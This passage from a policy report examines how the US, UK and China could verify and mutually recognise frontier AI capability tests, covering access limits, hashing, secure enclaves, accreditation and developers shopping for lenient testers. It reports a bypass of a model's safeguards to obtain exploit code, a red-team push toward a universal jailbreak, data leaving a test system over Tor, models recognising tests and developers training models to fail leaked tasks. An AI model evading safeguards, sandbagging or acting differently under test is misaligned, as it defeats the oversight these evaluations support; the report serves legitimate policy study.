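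Better verification would help with part of the problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, who works at Tsinghua, argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere can work out which abilities to test and how to check them without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology completely. A shared test could show both governments that a model had reached the warning level, but each would still have to be willing to stop its own company.

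## Access, secrecy and trust in exchanged results

The surest way to check a foreign test result is to run the test again. That requires access to the model and the test tasks, and either could help a rival make a weapon or break into a network. In 2026 Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos Preview, and in September even British testers lost early access to some American models. Several techniques would let a rival check part of a result without full access, but governments have hardly tried the most useful ones.

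### What a foreign tester would need

Suppose UK AISI announces that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and a Chinese institute wants to check the result.

| What the Chinese institute needs | Why | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with its filters off | To repeat the test | Dangerous abilities, and answers that a rival could use to train its own model |
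| The tasks | To judge how hard and realistic they are | Attack routes, unrepaired software flaws or steps towards a pathogen |
| The transcripts | To look for shortcuts, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test | Working attack code, prompts and tools |
| The grading rules | To see what counted as success | The correct answers, and the steps that the testers consider hardest |
| Details of the safeguards | To know whether they lowered the score | Ways around them |

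Even a score alone is useful intelligence. If Heron is unreleased, Beijing can learn from its score how far an American developer has got. The tasks may also reveal sensitive information about the tester's own country, because writing a realistic test of attacks on a power grid requires knowledge of how the grid works.

Sharing elicitation methods, which testers use to bring out a model's best performance, carries a different risk because a rival could learn a better method from a test report and use it to improve its own models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that some developers now build into their reasoning models.

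Allies already share much of what the table lists. As a trusted partner, UK AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters to measure what a model can do without them, but this makes the test more dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers had turned the filters off and given the model access to the open internet. After an incident at AISI that caused no real-world harm, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A developer would have more reason to worry about a tester in a rival country, whose security it could not inspect.

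### Why a shared test loses its value

A test stops measuring ability once developers can train on its tasks. Suppose Heron solves half of 100 cyber tasks, and 30 of the 100 then leak. If its developer trains it to solve all 30, and it still solves half of the other 70, its score rises from 50% to 65% even though it is no better at unfamiliar attacks. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train the model to fail the leaked tasks.

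Leaked cyber tests can also make models more dangerous. A computer can automatically score attempts on a cyber range, and reinforcement learning needs this kind of score, so anyone who obtained the range could use it to train a model to attack networks. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to develop that ability.

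Two institutes can compare their results with far fewer tasks if they both use the same ones, but each institute that holds a copy is another place from which the tasks could leak. The institutes can replace tasks regularly, but experts have to build each new cyber range or biology test, and the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

### How the United States restricted access in 2026

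On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to strengthen their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Glasswing grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institutions, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese access to the latest American models might help with cyber defence, but they would keep it off the agenda of US-China talks because it is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

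On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, so it would also have covered a British tester on secondment in Washington. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

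The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases.

The government then eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, but only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

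Washington also influenced the release of other models without a formal order. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports, citing CNBC's sources, that by August the White House was approving the lists of partners that could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disputed this.

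### What the restrictions meant for AISI

AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It remained the only one until September.

| Model | Could AISI test it early? |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
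| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly not, after a White House request |

The June order probably did AISI little lasting harm. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before launch. The minister did not say whether AISI could still use them. eWeek reports that AISI could later test Mythos 5 while other access was limited to selected American organisations.

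Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer withheld from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Politico later reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

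Washington reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on 11 October that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. But Mythos 5.1 had launched on 1 September, so AISI went without it for nearly six weeks.

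AISI's work on closed American models now depends on the White House as well as the developers. Narayan expressed confidence that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The University of Surrey has published advice that governments should negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would be more secure than AISI's present agreements with companies, although a later administration could still break it.

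### What rivals can share at least risk

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of mostly British and American researchers, assess four areas of technical cooperation for four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI abilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

| Area | What makes it safer | What makes it riskier |
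|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about a model or data centre | It can be limited to claims that both sides already know | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems; a partner could plant a backdoor |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and good practice | They mostly write down existing shared knowledge | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | General testing software reveals little | A partner could misuse computing power or tamper with the system |
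| Evaluations: tests of ability and safety | Tests for bias or false statements need few secrets | Tests for dangerous abilities can expose elicitation methods, weapons knowledge and the models themselves |

They conclude that cooperation is less challenging on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within each pair or advise governments to avoid the harder two. Their judgments are qualitative, and they don't try to weigh the benefits.

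Under these criteria, exchanging test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons is among the riskiest things rivals could do together. But developing a way to check such results falls under verification, one of the easier areas for cooperation. The United States and China could therefore build checking methods and try them out on harmless tests before either had to reveal a dangerous result.

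### Ways to check a result without seeing everything

The simplest remedy is to share methods and keep the dangerous tasks secret. A foreign government could then judge whether the procedure was sound, for example whether the testers allowed enough attempts. It would still have to trust that the testers had followed the procedure and that the hidden tasks were as hard as they claimed. Allies already share methods through the International Network's guidance and Britain's Inspect software, which several other national institutes use. MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States and China to exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques too. In a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because it could explain them without revealing sensitive weapons information.

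Testers could also replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need similar skills. A biology test might involve growing a harmless microbe, and a cyber test might use an invented company's software. The other side could run these tasks itself to check the score, but it would have to trust that success on them predicts success on the dangerous ones. The tester could support this by publishing several older models' scores on both sets, but nobody else could check the scores on the dangerous tasks, which would stay secret. Substitutes are also a weak test of safeguards, since a model may help with a harmless microbe and refuse to help with a pathogen. Institutes have tried part of this approach with the biology research questions in LAB-Bench, but none of the three countries seems to have shown that the scores predict help with a weapon.

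A third technique, publishing a cryptographic hash, lets a government commit to a result before revealing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file. UK AISI could put Heron's tasks, transcripts and scores in a file, add a long random number and publish only the hash. If it released the file a year later, Chinese testers could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the record. Without the random number, a rival could discover a short result such as "two of ten" by hashing every possible score and looking for a match.

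The institute could also hash the record of each task separately and let Chinese testers choose some to open. If 20 of 200 records were false and the testers opened 20 at random, they would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one false record. But they would also learn 20 of the tasks, and they might not recognise a good forgery, because a hash proves only that a record has not changed since it was hashed. They could check a record by rerunning the task if the model had open weights, but they would have to trust the transcript if it was closed. None of the three governments appears to have published a dangerous-capability result in this way, although the hashing would take almost no computing.

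A trusted third country could run the tests for both sides, so neither would have to show its tasks or models to the other. The two governments could check the third country's methods and compare its scores with their own. They would have to trust its competence, neutrality and ability to keep secrets, and that each developer had supplied the model it really uses. Britain is an obvious candidate. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered it as an "honest broker" for global AI standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI suits such a role because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

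AISI already tests American and Chinese models, but not at the joint request of Washington and Beijing. The events of September weaken AISI's claim to independence, because the White House could cut off its access again if AISI shared too much with China. Singapore might look more neutral to Beijing, but it did not receive Mythos Preview.

The most ambitious remedy is to run the test inside secured hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would work in three steps:

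1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on it.
2. The developer supplies the model and the foreign institute supplies the tasks, each in encrypted form.
3. The processor decrypts them inside the sealed area, runs the test and releases only the score, with a digital signature that identifies the program and the files it used.

Both sides could verify that the agreed program had produced the score, but they would have to trust that the chip had no hidden weakness. That would be difficult for China if the chip were American and for the United States if it were Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing surveillance flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution and letting the observed country inspect the aircraft first.

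If only the score leaves the sealed area, nobody can read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated or recognised the test. A cyber range with 20 machines is harder to seal than a list of questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that a secure environment can keep test data private, but the United States and China do not appear to have tried one together.

### Hiding a result or exaggerating a rival's

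These techniques help less if a government wants to mislead. It might hide a dangerous result about its own country's model to avoid foreign pressure, or to keep a useful cyber weapon secret. It might exaggerate a rival's abilities to justify more spending or fewer restrictions at home.

Anyone reading a government's test reports has to allow for false ones. Suppose 30% of new models have some dangerous ability, the tests always detect it, and the government reports half of the dangerous models as safe. It then reports 85% of all models as safe, made up of the 70% that are safe and another 15% that aren't. A model reported as safe therefore has about an 18% chance of being dangerous (15/85). That is lower than the 30% chance before the report, but with honest reporting it would be zero.

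A government can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish. If Heron's true success rate on the range is 20%, an institute could run five separate tests of ten attempts each and publish only one. It would have about a 47% chance of getting at least one test with four or more successes, which could make Heron look dangerous, and about a 43% chance of getting at least one with no successes, which could make it look safe. Announcing each test in advance and publishing a hash of every result would make such selection much harder.

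The British government told Parliament in January 2026 that it gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AISI found nothing, kept a result private or never tested the model. The American center has stopped publishing its reports on models, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Foreign governments therefore have less published evidence to check. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money.

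The dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard it is to judge a claim when all the parties have a stake in it. At first the US government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic, which was losing business, called the finding minor and said eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But according to The Stack, the leader of AISI's red team had just reported "substantial progress" towards one. Both statements could be true, but an outsider could not tell how close AISI had come.

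Lying about an open-weight model is riskier than lying about a closed one. If UK AISI and CAISI had exaggerated Kimi K3's hacking ability, Chinese institutes could now gather evidence against them by testing the model themselves.

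## How mutual recognition of tests would work

Governments routinely accept foreign tests of radios, electrical appliances and chemicals, so the procedure is well established. The United States, Britain and China belong to the same international arrangement for accrediting laboratories, but an American regulator still voted in October 2026 to reject tests of electronics done in mainland China, however good the laboratory. For AI, Britain and the United States could fairly soon accept each other's test evidence, while the United States and China could at most start with joint tests.

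### The steps for an ordinary product

Suppose a company makes a wireless router in Britain and wants to sell it in the United States without testing it twice. The two governments need six steps:

1. **Common requirements.** They agree which rules the laboratory will test against. The two countries don't need identical rules, because a British laboratory can test the router against American limits on radio interference.
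2. **Accreditation.** An independent body checks the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Its assessors examine the staff's competence, the methods and equipment, the estimates of uncertainty, and whether anyone could press the laboratory to change a result. Accreditation covers only a stated list of tests.
3. **Comparison tests.** Several laboratories measure the same object and compare their results, which is called proficiency testing.
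4. **Designation.** Each government gives the other a list of accredited laboratories that it vouches for.
5. **Acceptance.** The American regulator, or a certifier acting for it, uses the British report without repeating the test.
6. **Suspension.** If a laboratory loses its competence or independence, the regulator stops accepting its new reports, usually after giving it a chance to respond.

Accreditation bodies also check each other. UKAS, the British accreditor, says that its foreign counterparts evaluate it against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and then treat reports from the laboratories it accredits as technically equivalent to those from laboratories they accredit themselves.

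The first step is encouraging for AI, because it means countries could rely on each other's testers without agreeing on a capability threshold. A British institute could run Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, on a cyber range and report whether it met an American limit, a Chinese limit or both. But the institute would have to know the limits, and the White House has kept its threshold for a "covered frontier model" secret.

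The second step would raise a question about independence in the United States. NIST, which houses the American testing center CAISSI, also runs an accreditation body, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). If NVLAP accredited CAISSI, NIST would in effect be accrediting itself. Accreditation by another American body or a foreign one would be more convincing.

### How two laboratories show that they agree

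Laboratories often use a proficiency score, written E<sub>n</sub>, to decide whether a result agrees with a reference:

E<sub>n</sub> = (x − X) / √(U<sub>x</sub>² + U<sub>X</sub>²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference, and U<sub>x</sub> and U<sub>X</sub> are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, so it covers the true value about 95% of the time. The laboratory passes if the score lies between −1 and 1.

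In the earlier example, Institute A found that Heron solved 62% of 100 cyber tasks, and Institute B found 70% on a separate set. Their expanded uncertainties are about 9.7 and 9.2 points. With Institute A as the reference,

E<sub>n</sub> = (70 − 62) / √(9.2² + 9.7²) = 8 / 13.4 = 0.6

Institute B passes, but if both governments required extra safeguards at 65%, its result would trigger them and Institute A's would not. The proficiency score shows whether two results are compatible, given their uncertainty, and compatible results can still fall on opposite sides of a limit.

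A recognition agreement for AI would therefore need a decision rule as well as a threshold. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to state how it accounted for uncertainty, but it lets regulators choose the rule. Under the cautious rule described earlier, which uses the whole 95% interval, either institute's result would lead to the same action.

A careless institute can also pass more easily than a careful one. If Institute B had used only 25 tasks and Heron had solved 20 of them, Institute B's result would have been 80%, with an expanded uncertainty of 16 points. The score would have been 18/18.7, or 0.96, so Institute B would have passed despite an 18-point gap. If both institutes had used 1,000 tasks and found 62% and 70%, the gap would have been only 8 points, but the score would have been 1.9 and Institute B would have failed. An AI scheme should therefore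 set a maximum uncertainty that every institute must meet before anyone calculates a score.

The formula also assumes that the two results have independent errors. When both institutes use the same tasks, they share much of the error from the choice of tasks, so the formula is too lenient. In the earlier case, of the 100 shared tasks, Heron solved ten only at Institute B and two only at Institute A. The ordinary formula still gives 0.6. If the institutes instead use the uncertainty of the task-by-task difference, the score is about 1.2, which is a fail, and they would be right to look for a difference in their settings.

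It is also difficult to find a reference result to compare the institutes' tests against, because nobody knows a model's true success rate. For a steel weight, a national laboratory can provide the reference because it measures far more precisely than the laboratories it checks. The institutes could create a reference by running an open-weight model, with its version and settings fixed, many times on a large set of tasks. Each institute that wanted recognition would then test the same model.

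The International Network's 2024 pilot on school mathematics came close to this. Assuming the teams used all 1,319 questions in the public test set, Singapore's first result of 89.9% scores −3.3 against the American 96.4%, which is a clear fail. After the teams corrected the settings, Singapore's 96.2% scores −0.1. Britain's 94.8% scores about −1.0, right at the limit. The method would have detected the faulty settings, at least for a harmless test with one right answer per question.

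### Who belongs to the existing arrangements

The table shows four arrangements that governments or accreditors already use.

| Arrangement | What members accept | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International accreditation arrangement, formerly run by ILAC | That a laboratory accredited by another member is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IECEE scheme | Test reports and certificates for electrical products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
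| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement | Security certificates for IT products | Yes, issues and accepts | Yes, only accepts since 2019 | No |
| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data | Safety tests of chemicals | Yes | Yes | No |

The accreditation arrangement includes bodies from countries whose governments disagree on much else. ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, lists China's national accreditor, CNAS, as having joined for testing on 2 November 2000, the same day as the American bodies A2LA and NVLAP. It also lists accreditors from Russia and Iran. Assessors can apparently judge whether a laboratory measures properly even when their countries have unresolved political disputes.

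The Global Accreditation Cooperation took over this arrangement on 1 January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation* by ANAB, another American accreditor. The new organisation also replaced the International Accreditation Forum, which handled certificates for companies' management systems, and IAF (2026) announced that a single arrangement would cover the fields of both predecessors. Laboratories can keep using the old marks until at least January 2029, so the merger does not by itself remove anyone's recognition.

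The arrangement can give an American regulator evidence that a Chinese laboratory is competent, but it does not oblige the regulator to accept the laboratory's reports, because the signatories are accreditation bodies and not governments. UKAS's description of the aim as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere" is therefore too optimistic.

The IECEE scheme goes further. An approved laboratory tests a manufacturer's product, such as a kettle, against an international safety standard, and a national certification body issues a certificate with the test report. Certifiers in other member countries can use these documents to grant their own national marks. Countries declare where their rules differ from the international standard, for example because their mains voltage is different, and the laboratory can test for those differences at the same time.

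The closest precedent for mutual recognition of frontier AI tests is the arrangement under which countries recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates. The Common Criteria are shared rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Members have to accept certificates only for fairly basic evaluations or for evaluations against jointly written requirements, and they can refuse a certificate when a product will protect classified information. China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard but has not joined the arrangement, so it shares the method without mutual recognition of certificates. A shared AI testing manual would, by itself, achieve at most the same result.

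Mutual Acceptance of Data requires laboratories to follow agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, a set of rules for planning, recording and storing studies. National inspectors check the laboratories. If a study meets the rules, other members must accept its data, but they may draw their own conclusions about the chemical. Britain could accept an American study of a substance's effects on fish and ban the substance even if the United States allows it. China has not joined the system, although some countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, have.

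### How China's laboratories lost American recognition

The United States recently made recognition of a laboratory depend on its ownership and location as well as its competence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, has used accredited laboratories in China to check phones and other devices. One of these laboratories belonged to CAICT, the Chinese state institute that also tests AI models.

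The laboratory had contributed to thousands of approvals since 2007. The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) ended its recognition on 12 February because the Chinese state owned the laboratory. The laboratory replied that it worked strictly under ISO/IEC 17025 and that the FCC had no evidence against its quality or technical competence. The FCC didn't claim to have any. Under its rules, ownership or control by a "foreign adversary" is sufficient grounds for withdrawing recognition, and the Commerce Department has designated China as one.

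Withdrawing recognition took about five months. The FCC notified the laboratory in September 2025, opened a formal proceeding in October, considered a second response in November and withdrew recognition in February. The FCC stopped accepting tests done after the withdrawal. An AI developer could release several models in that time, so an agreement on AI tests would need a way to suspend an institute during an investigation.

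Partial state ownership can also disqualify a laboratory. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen lost recognition in November because a Chinese state company owned 15% of it, above the FCC's 10% limit. A subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS owned the rest and appointed seven of the laboratory's ten directors. If an American AI regulator copied this rule, a jointly owned US-Chinese testing laboratory would probably fail it, even if the Chinese side could not control the results.

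In October the FCC went further and voted to bar all laboratories in mainland China, whoever owns them, from testing US electronics starting in December 2028. According to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that China tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American laboratories about 4%. He warned that laboratories see confidential information months before a product is released and could steal intellectual property or approve insecure equipment. An AI tester with access to an unreleased model would raise the same worries, with much more at stake.

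The FCC also objected that China does not accept tests from American laboratories. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) explains that the new rules recognise only laboratories in the United States or in countries that have a mutual recognition or reciprocal trade agreement with it. Britain and Hong Kong qualify, but mainland China does not. A company cannot avoid the rule by keeping its headquarters in London and testing in Shenzhen. Products that the FCC authorises before the deadline will keep their approval without a new test.

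Canada is more flexible. It has no recognition agreement with China, but ISED's *List of Recognized Accreditation Bodies for Non-MRA Countries* allows American accreditors, including A2LA and ANAB, to assess laboratories there. Canada can rely on a Chinese laboratory because it trusts the American body that inspected it. A similar route for AI might use a British or Singaporean accreditor to assess a Chinese institute. But the FCC's new rules would block this route for radio equipment, since they also exclude accreditation work done in mainland China.

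None of these FCC rules applies to AI models. But they make American recognition of a Chinese state institute's AI tests look very unlikely for now, because Washington has rejected such institutes as testers of far less sensitive products. American recognition of British tests faces no such barrier. The FCC has created a fast-track review for devices tested in the United States or in partner countries, and the American government could similarly shorten its own examination of a model that UK AISI had already tested.

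### What carries over to models that change monthly

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A security evaluation of an IT product can take six months, and a certificate that took that long would have applied to a model Anthropic had already replaced. Governments would have to adapt the precedents to this pace of releases.

AI institutes could keep their accreditation because it applies to the laboratory, not to each product. Accreditors can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within set limits without a new assessment each time. An AI institute could then add a harder cyber range once models could reliably complete the old one, provided it followed an approved procedure for building and checking ranges.

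Under the Common Criteria, a certificate covers an exact version of a product. A developer who changes the product describes the change and its likely effect on security. The product can keep its certificate after a minor change but needs a new evaluation after a major one. Governments could apply the same rule to AI models and treat further training, new tools, weaker safeguards or the release of the weights as major changes.

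Developers of AI models may find it harder to tell a minor change from a major one. A small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals, and software around the model can raise its score without changing its parameters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that many companies build products on another company's model, which the developer may update without warning. A company could then hold a certificate for a product that had changed without its knowledge.

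Testers could run a short check after each update, but a very short one would miss real changes. Suppose an update raises Heron's true success rate from 62% to 72%, and the institute tests each version on a different set of 30 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 12 points, larger than the 10-point change. The institute could do better by giving both versions the same tasks, or by setting an expiry date, such as 90 days, after which it must repeat the full test.

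A list of national differences like the IECEE's would also be useful for AI testing. The United States, Britain and China could agree on a common cyber test and let each country add its own requirements. China could keep its checks of political content, and the United States could keep a classified module. A country that accepted a foreign report would then skip only the common test.

Some assumptions behind product testing don't carry over to AI models. A laboratory tests a few routers and assumes that the factory will make the rest the same way, but users of an AI model can give it new tools, new instructions and far more computing power than the testers did. Ordinary products also don't usually detect that they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars were found in 2015 to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but engineers had written that software on purpose, whereas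 a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. European regulators responded by adding emissions tests on real roads. Monitoring models in real use would be a comparable addition for AI.

### How far the AI proposals go

The least ambitious proposals would make national rules and standards more compatible. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations University, compares Britain, China, South Korea and Singapore, but not the United States. It covers self-driving cars, education and data flows between countries, which have little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A researcher at CAICT led the Chinese part, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime paid for the work.

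Chin and colleagues recommend a global benchmark for AI safety and security, and standards that countries write together without duplicating work. They also suggest that developers disclose how their systems work so that each institution can judge them by its own principles. None of their listed recommendations would oblige a country to accept another's dangerous-capability test. The study shows that British and Chinese experts can work on common rules, though it covers fields where neither government has much to hide.

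The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 explicitly mentions recognition of test results as a step after joint evaluations. It also proposes reviewing major version updates, recording a date for the next review, and reporting a model's abilities separately from the risk that remains after safeguards. These details suit fast-changing models. But the report doesn't set a deadline for recognition or specify which tests should come first.

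It also finds that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement". That figure overstates how common recognition is, because a country can qualify without accepting any foreign tests. It can do so by taking part in a cross-border AI investigation, ruling on a foreign AI provider, and having either a channel for foreign complaints or a review of foreign services. The report also uses membership of the general accreditation arrangement as an indicator, but requires it only for the highest grade.

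A second route is for the testing institutes to write common standards. The International Network's July guidance is a start, but it leaves out agents and uplift studies, and China had no part in it. Governments could instead work through the ISO and IEC committee on AI, in which all three countries take part. That would give China a vote, but an ISO standard typically takes about three years. The institutes can work faster because they represent a smaller group of friendly countries, but China might reject their standards for the same reason.

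The ISO and IEC committee has already produced a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The Asia-Pacific accreditation cooperation lists these systems among its members' fields of work (APAC, 2026). A certificate for such a system covers how a company manages AI. It could confirm that Heron's developer has a procedure for cyber tests without revealing that Heron took over a network. Governments should not assume that recognising these certificates means recognising capability tests.

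*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) proposes certification and assurance as the "unifying layer" between different national rules. Its plan for governments puts verification systems in the third and fourth years and cross-border integration in the fourth and fifth. That pace is plausible for ordinary AI products. For frontier models, however, none of today's tests is likely to remain useful for five years, so governments would have to recognise a procedure for renewing tests rather than a fixed set of tasks.

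*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most far-reaching proposal. The national institutes would first run evaluations and develop their network, and an international agency would later monitor whether countries met common safeguards. Only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced AI chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but it would also make recognition a condition of trade. China already objects to American chip controls and would probably see certification as an extension of them.

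Belfield's plan also depends on frontier models needing ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms changed this. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train suggests that better algorithms are changing it. A country without the latest chips may still manage to train a dangerous model, so the threat of losing them would be weaker.

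### Accepting the evidence without the verdict

Safety cases offer a more modest form of recognition. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, which Lee and colleagues divide into claims, arguments and evidence. They don't propose an agreement between countries, but these are parts that one government could accept from another.

Suppose UK AISI reports as evidence that Heron finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens each. The British government might claim that Heron is safe enough for limited release, arguing that only vetted security firms will use it and that the range had no active defenders. The American government could accept the test results as fact but reject the argument, for example because it doubts that the developer can vet its customers properly.

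Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, governments accept each other's chemical safety test data but decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The same arrangement suits AI because it lets the United States and Britain share the cost of testing. It also avoids the worst consequence of conflicting thresholds, since neither government has to adopt the other's limit. UK AISI and CAISI already publish some joint results, so a formal agreement to accept each other's evidence would be a fairly small step.

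Mutual recognition would still require trust, because the American government would need a complete record of the test and some way to check the confidential parts. Its decision in September to withhold new models from AISI suggests that this exchange could easily stop. A recognition agreement should therefore guarantee access to models as well as acceptance of reports, since without access Britain might be unable to produce the evidence it had a right to submit.

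Lee and colleagues also describe a validator, which checks that a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic, and a registry that stores approved versions. Governments could use the registry to see which version of Heron a foreign report covered and whether anyone had since withdrawn the report. China could take part when a model is open-weight, since any institute could download it and repeat a public test.

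### Would developers choose the laxest tester?

If a pass in any one country opened the market in all three, a developer would have reason to look for the easiest test. Faveri and colleagues call the general problem "regulatory venue shopping" and see consistent rules as a way to avoid it. An AI tester could make a test easier without faking results by limiting how many tokens a model may use. UK AISI found that no model had finished the test The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an institute that allowed only 10 million would have cleared every model on that test.

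The history of radio testing gives the worry some support. The FCC says it used to accept tests only from laboratories in the United States and in countries with recognition agreements. After it dropped this condition in 2015, the share of testing done in countries without such agreements rose to more than 75%. Companies do move their tests when they can, but many make their products in China, where a laboratory near the factory is convenient and probably cheaper. The figures don't show that these laboratories were less strict.

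Being able to choose among institutes would help a developer even if all of them were equally strict. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 72%, the limit is 65%, and each institute uses 100 tasks. A single institute would score Heron below the limit about 5% of the time. If the developer could go to three institutes and show only the best result, its chance of getting at least one such score would be about 14%. The developer would gain much more if the model were closer to the limit. With a true rate of 66%, the chance would rise from about 38% with one institute to about 76% with three.

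Governments can remove most of this advantage. They could require developers to register every test in advance and disclose every result, or let the receiving government choose the institute. They could also use the most cautious result, although this would hold back more models that are actually below the limit. Minimum token budgets and regular comparison tests would expose a consistently lenient institute. Surprise retests would also help, since an institute might work harder when it knew others would check its score.

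The danger is greater with private evaluators than with government institutes. AISI and CAISI do not compete for customers, but a commercial evaluator that depends on developers' fees could lose business by being strict. Accreditation is meant to control this conflict of interest, and it must do so if governments recognise private AI tests.

The objection is also much stronger against recognising verdicts than against recognising evidence. If Britain had to honour another country's approval of Heron, a lenient test would be enough to bring the model onto the British market. British officials who accepted only the evidence would see the 10-million-token limit in the report and could ask for a longer test.

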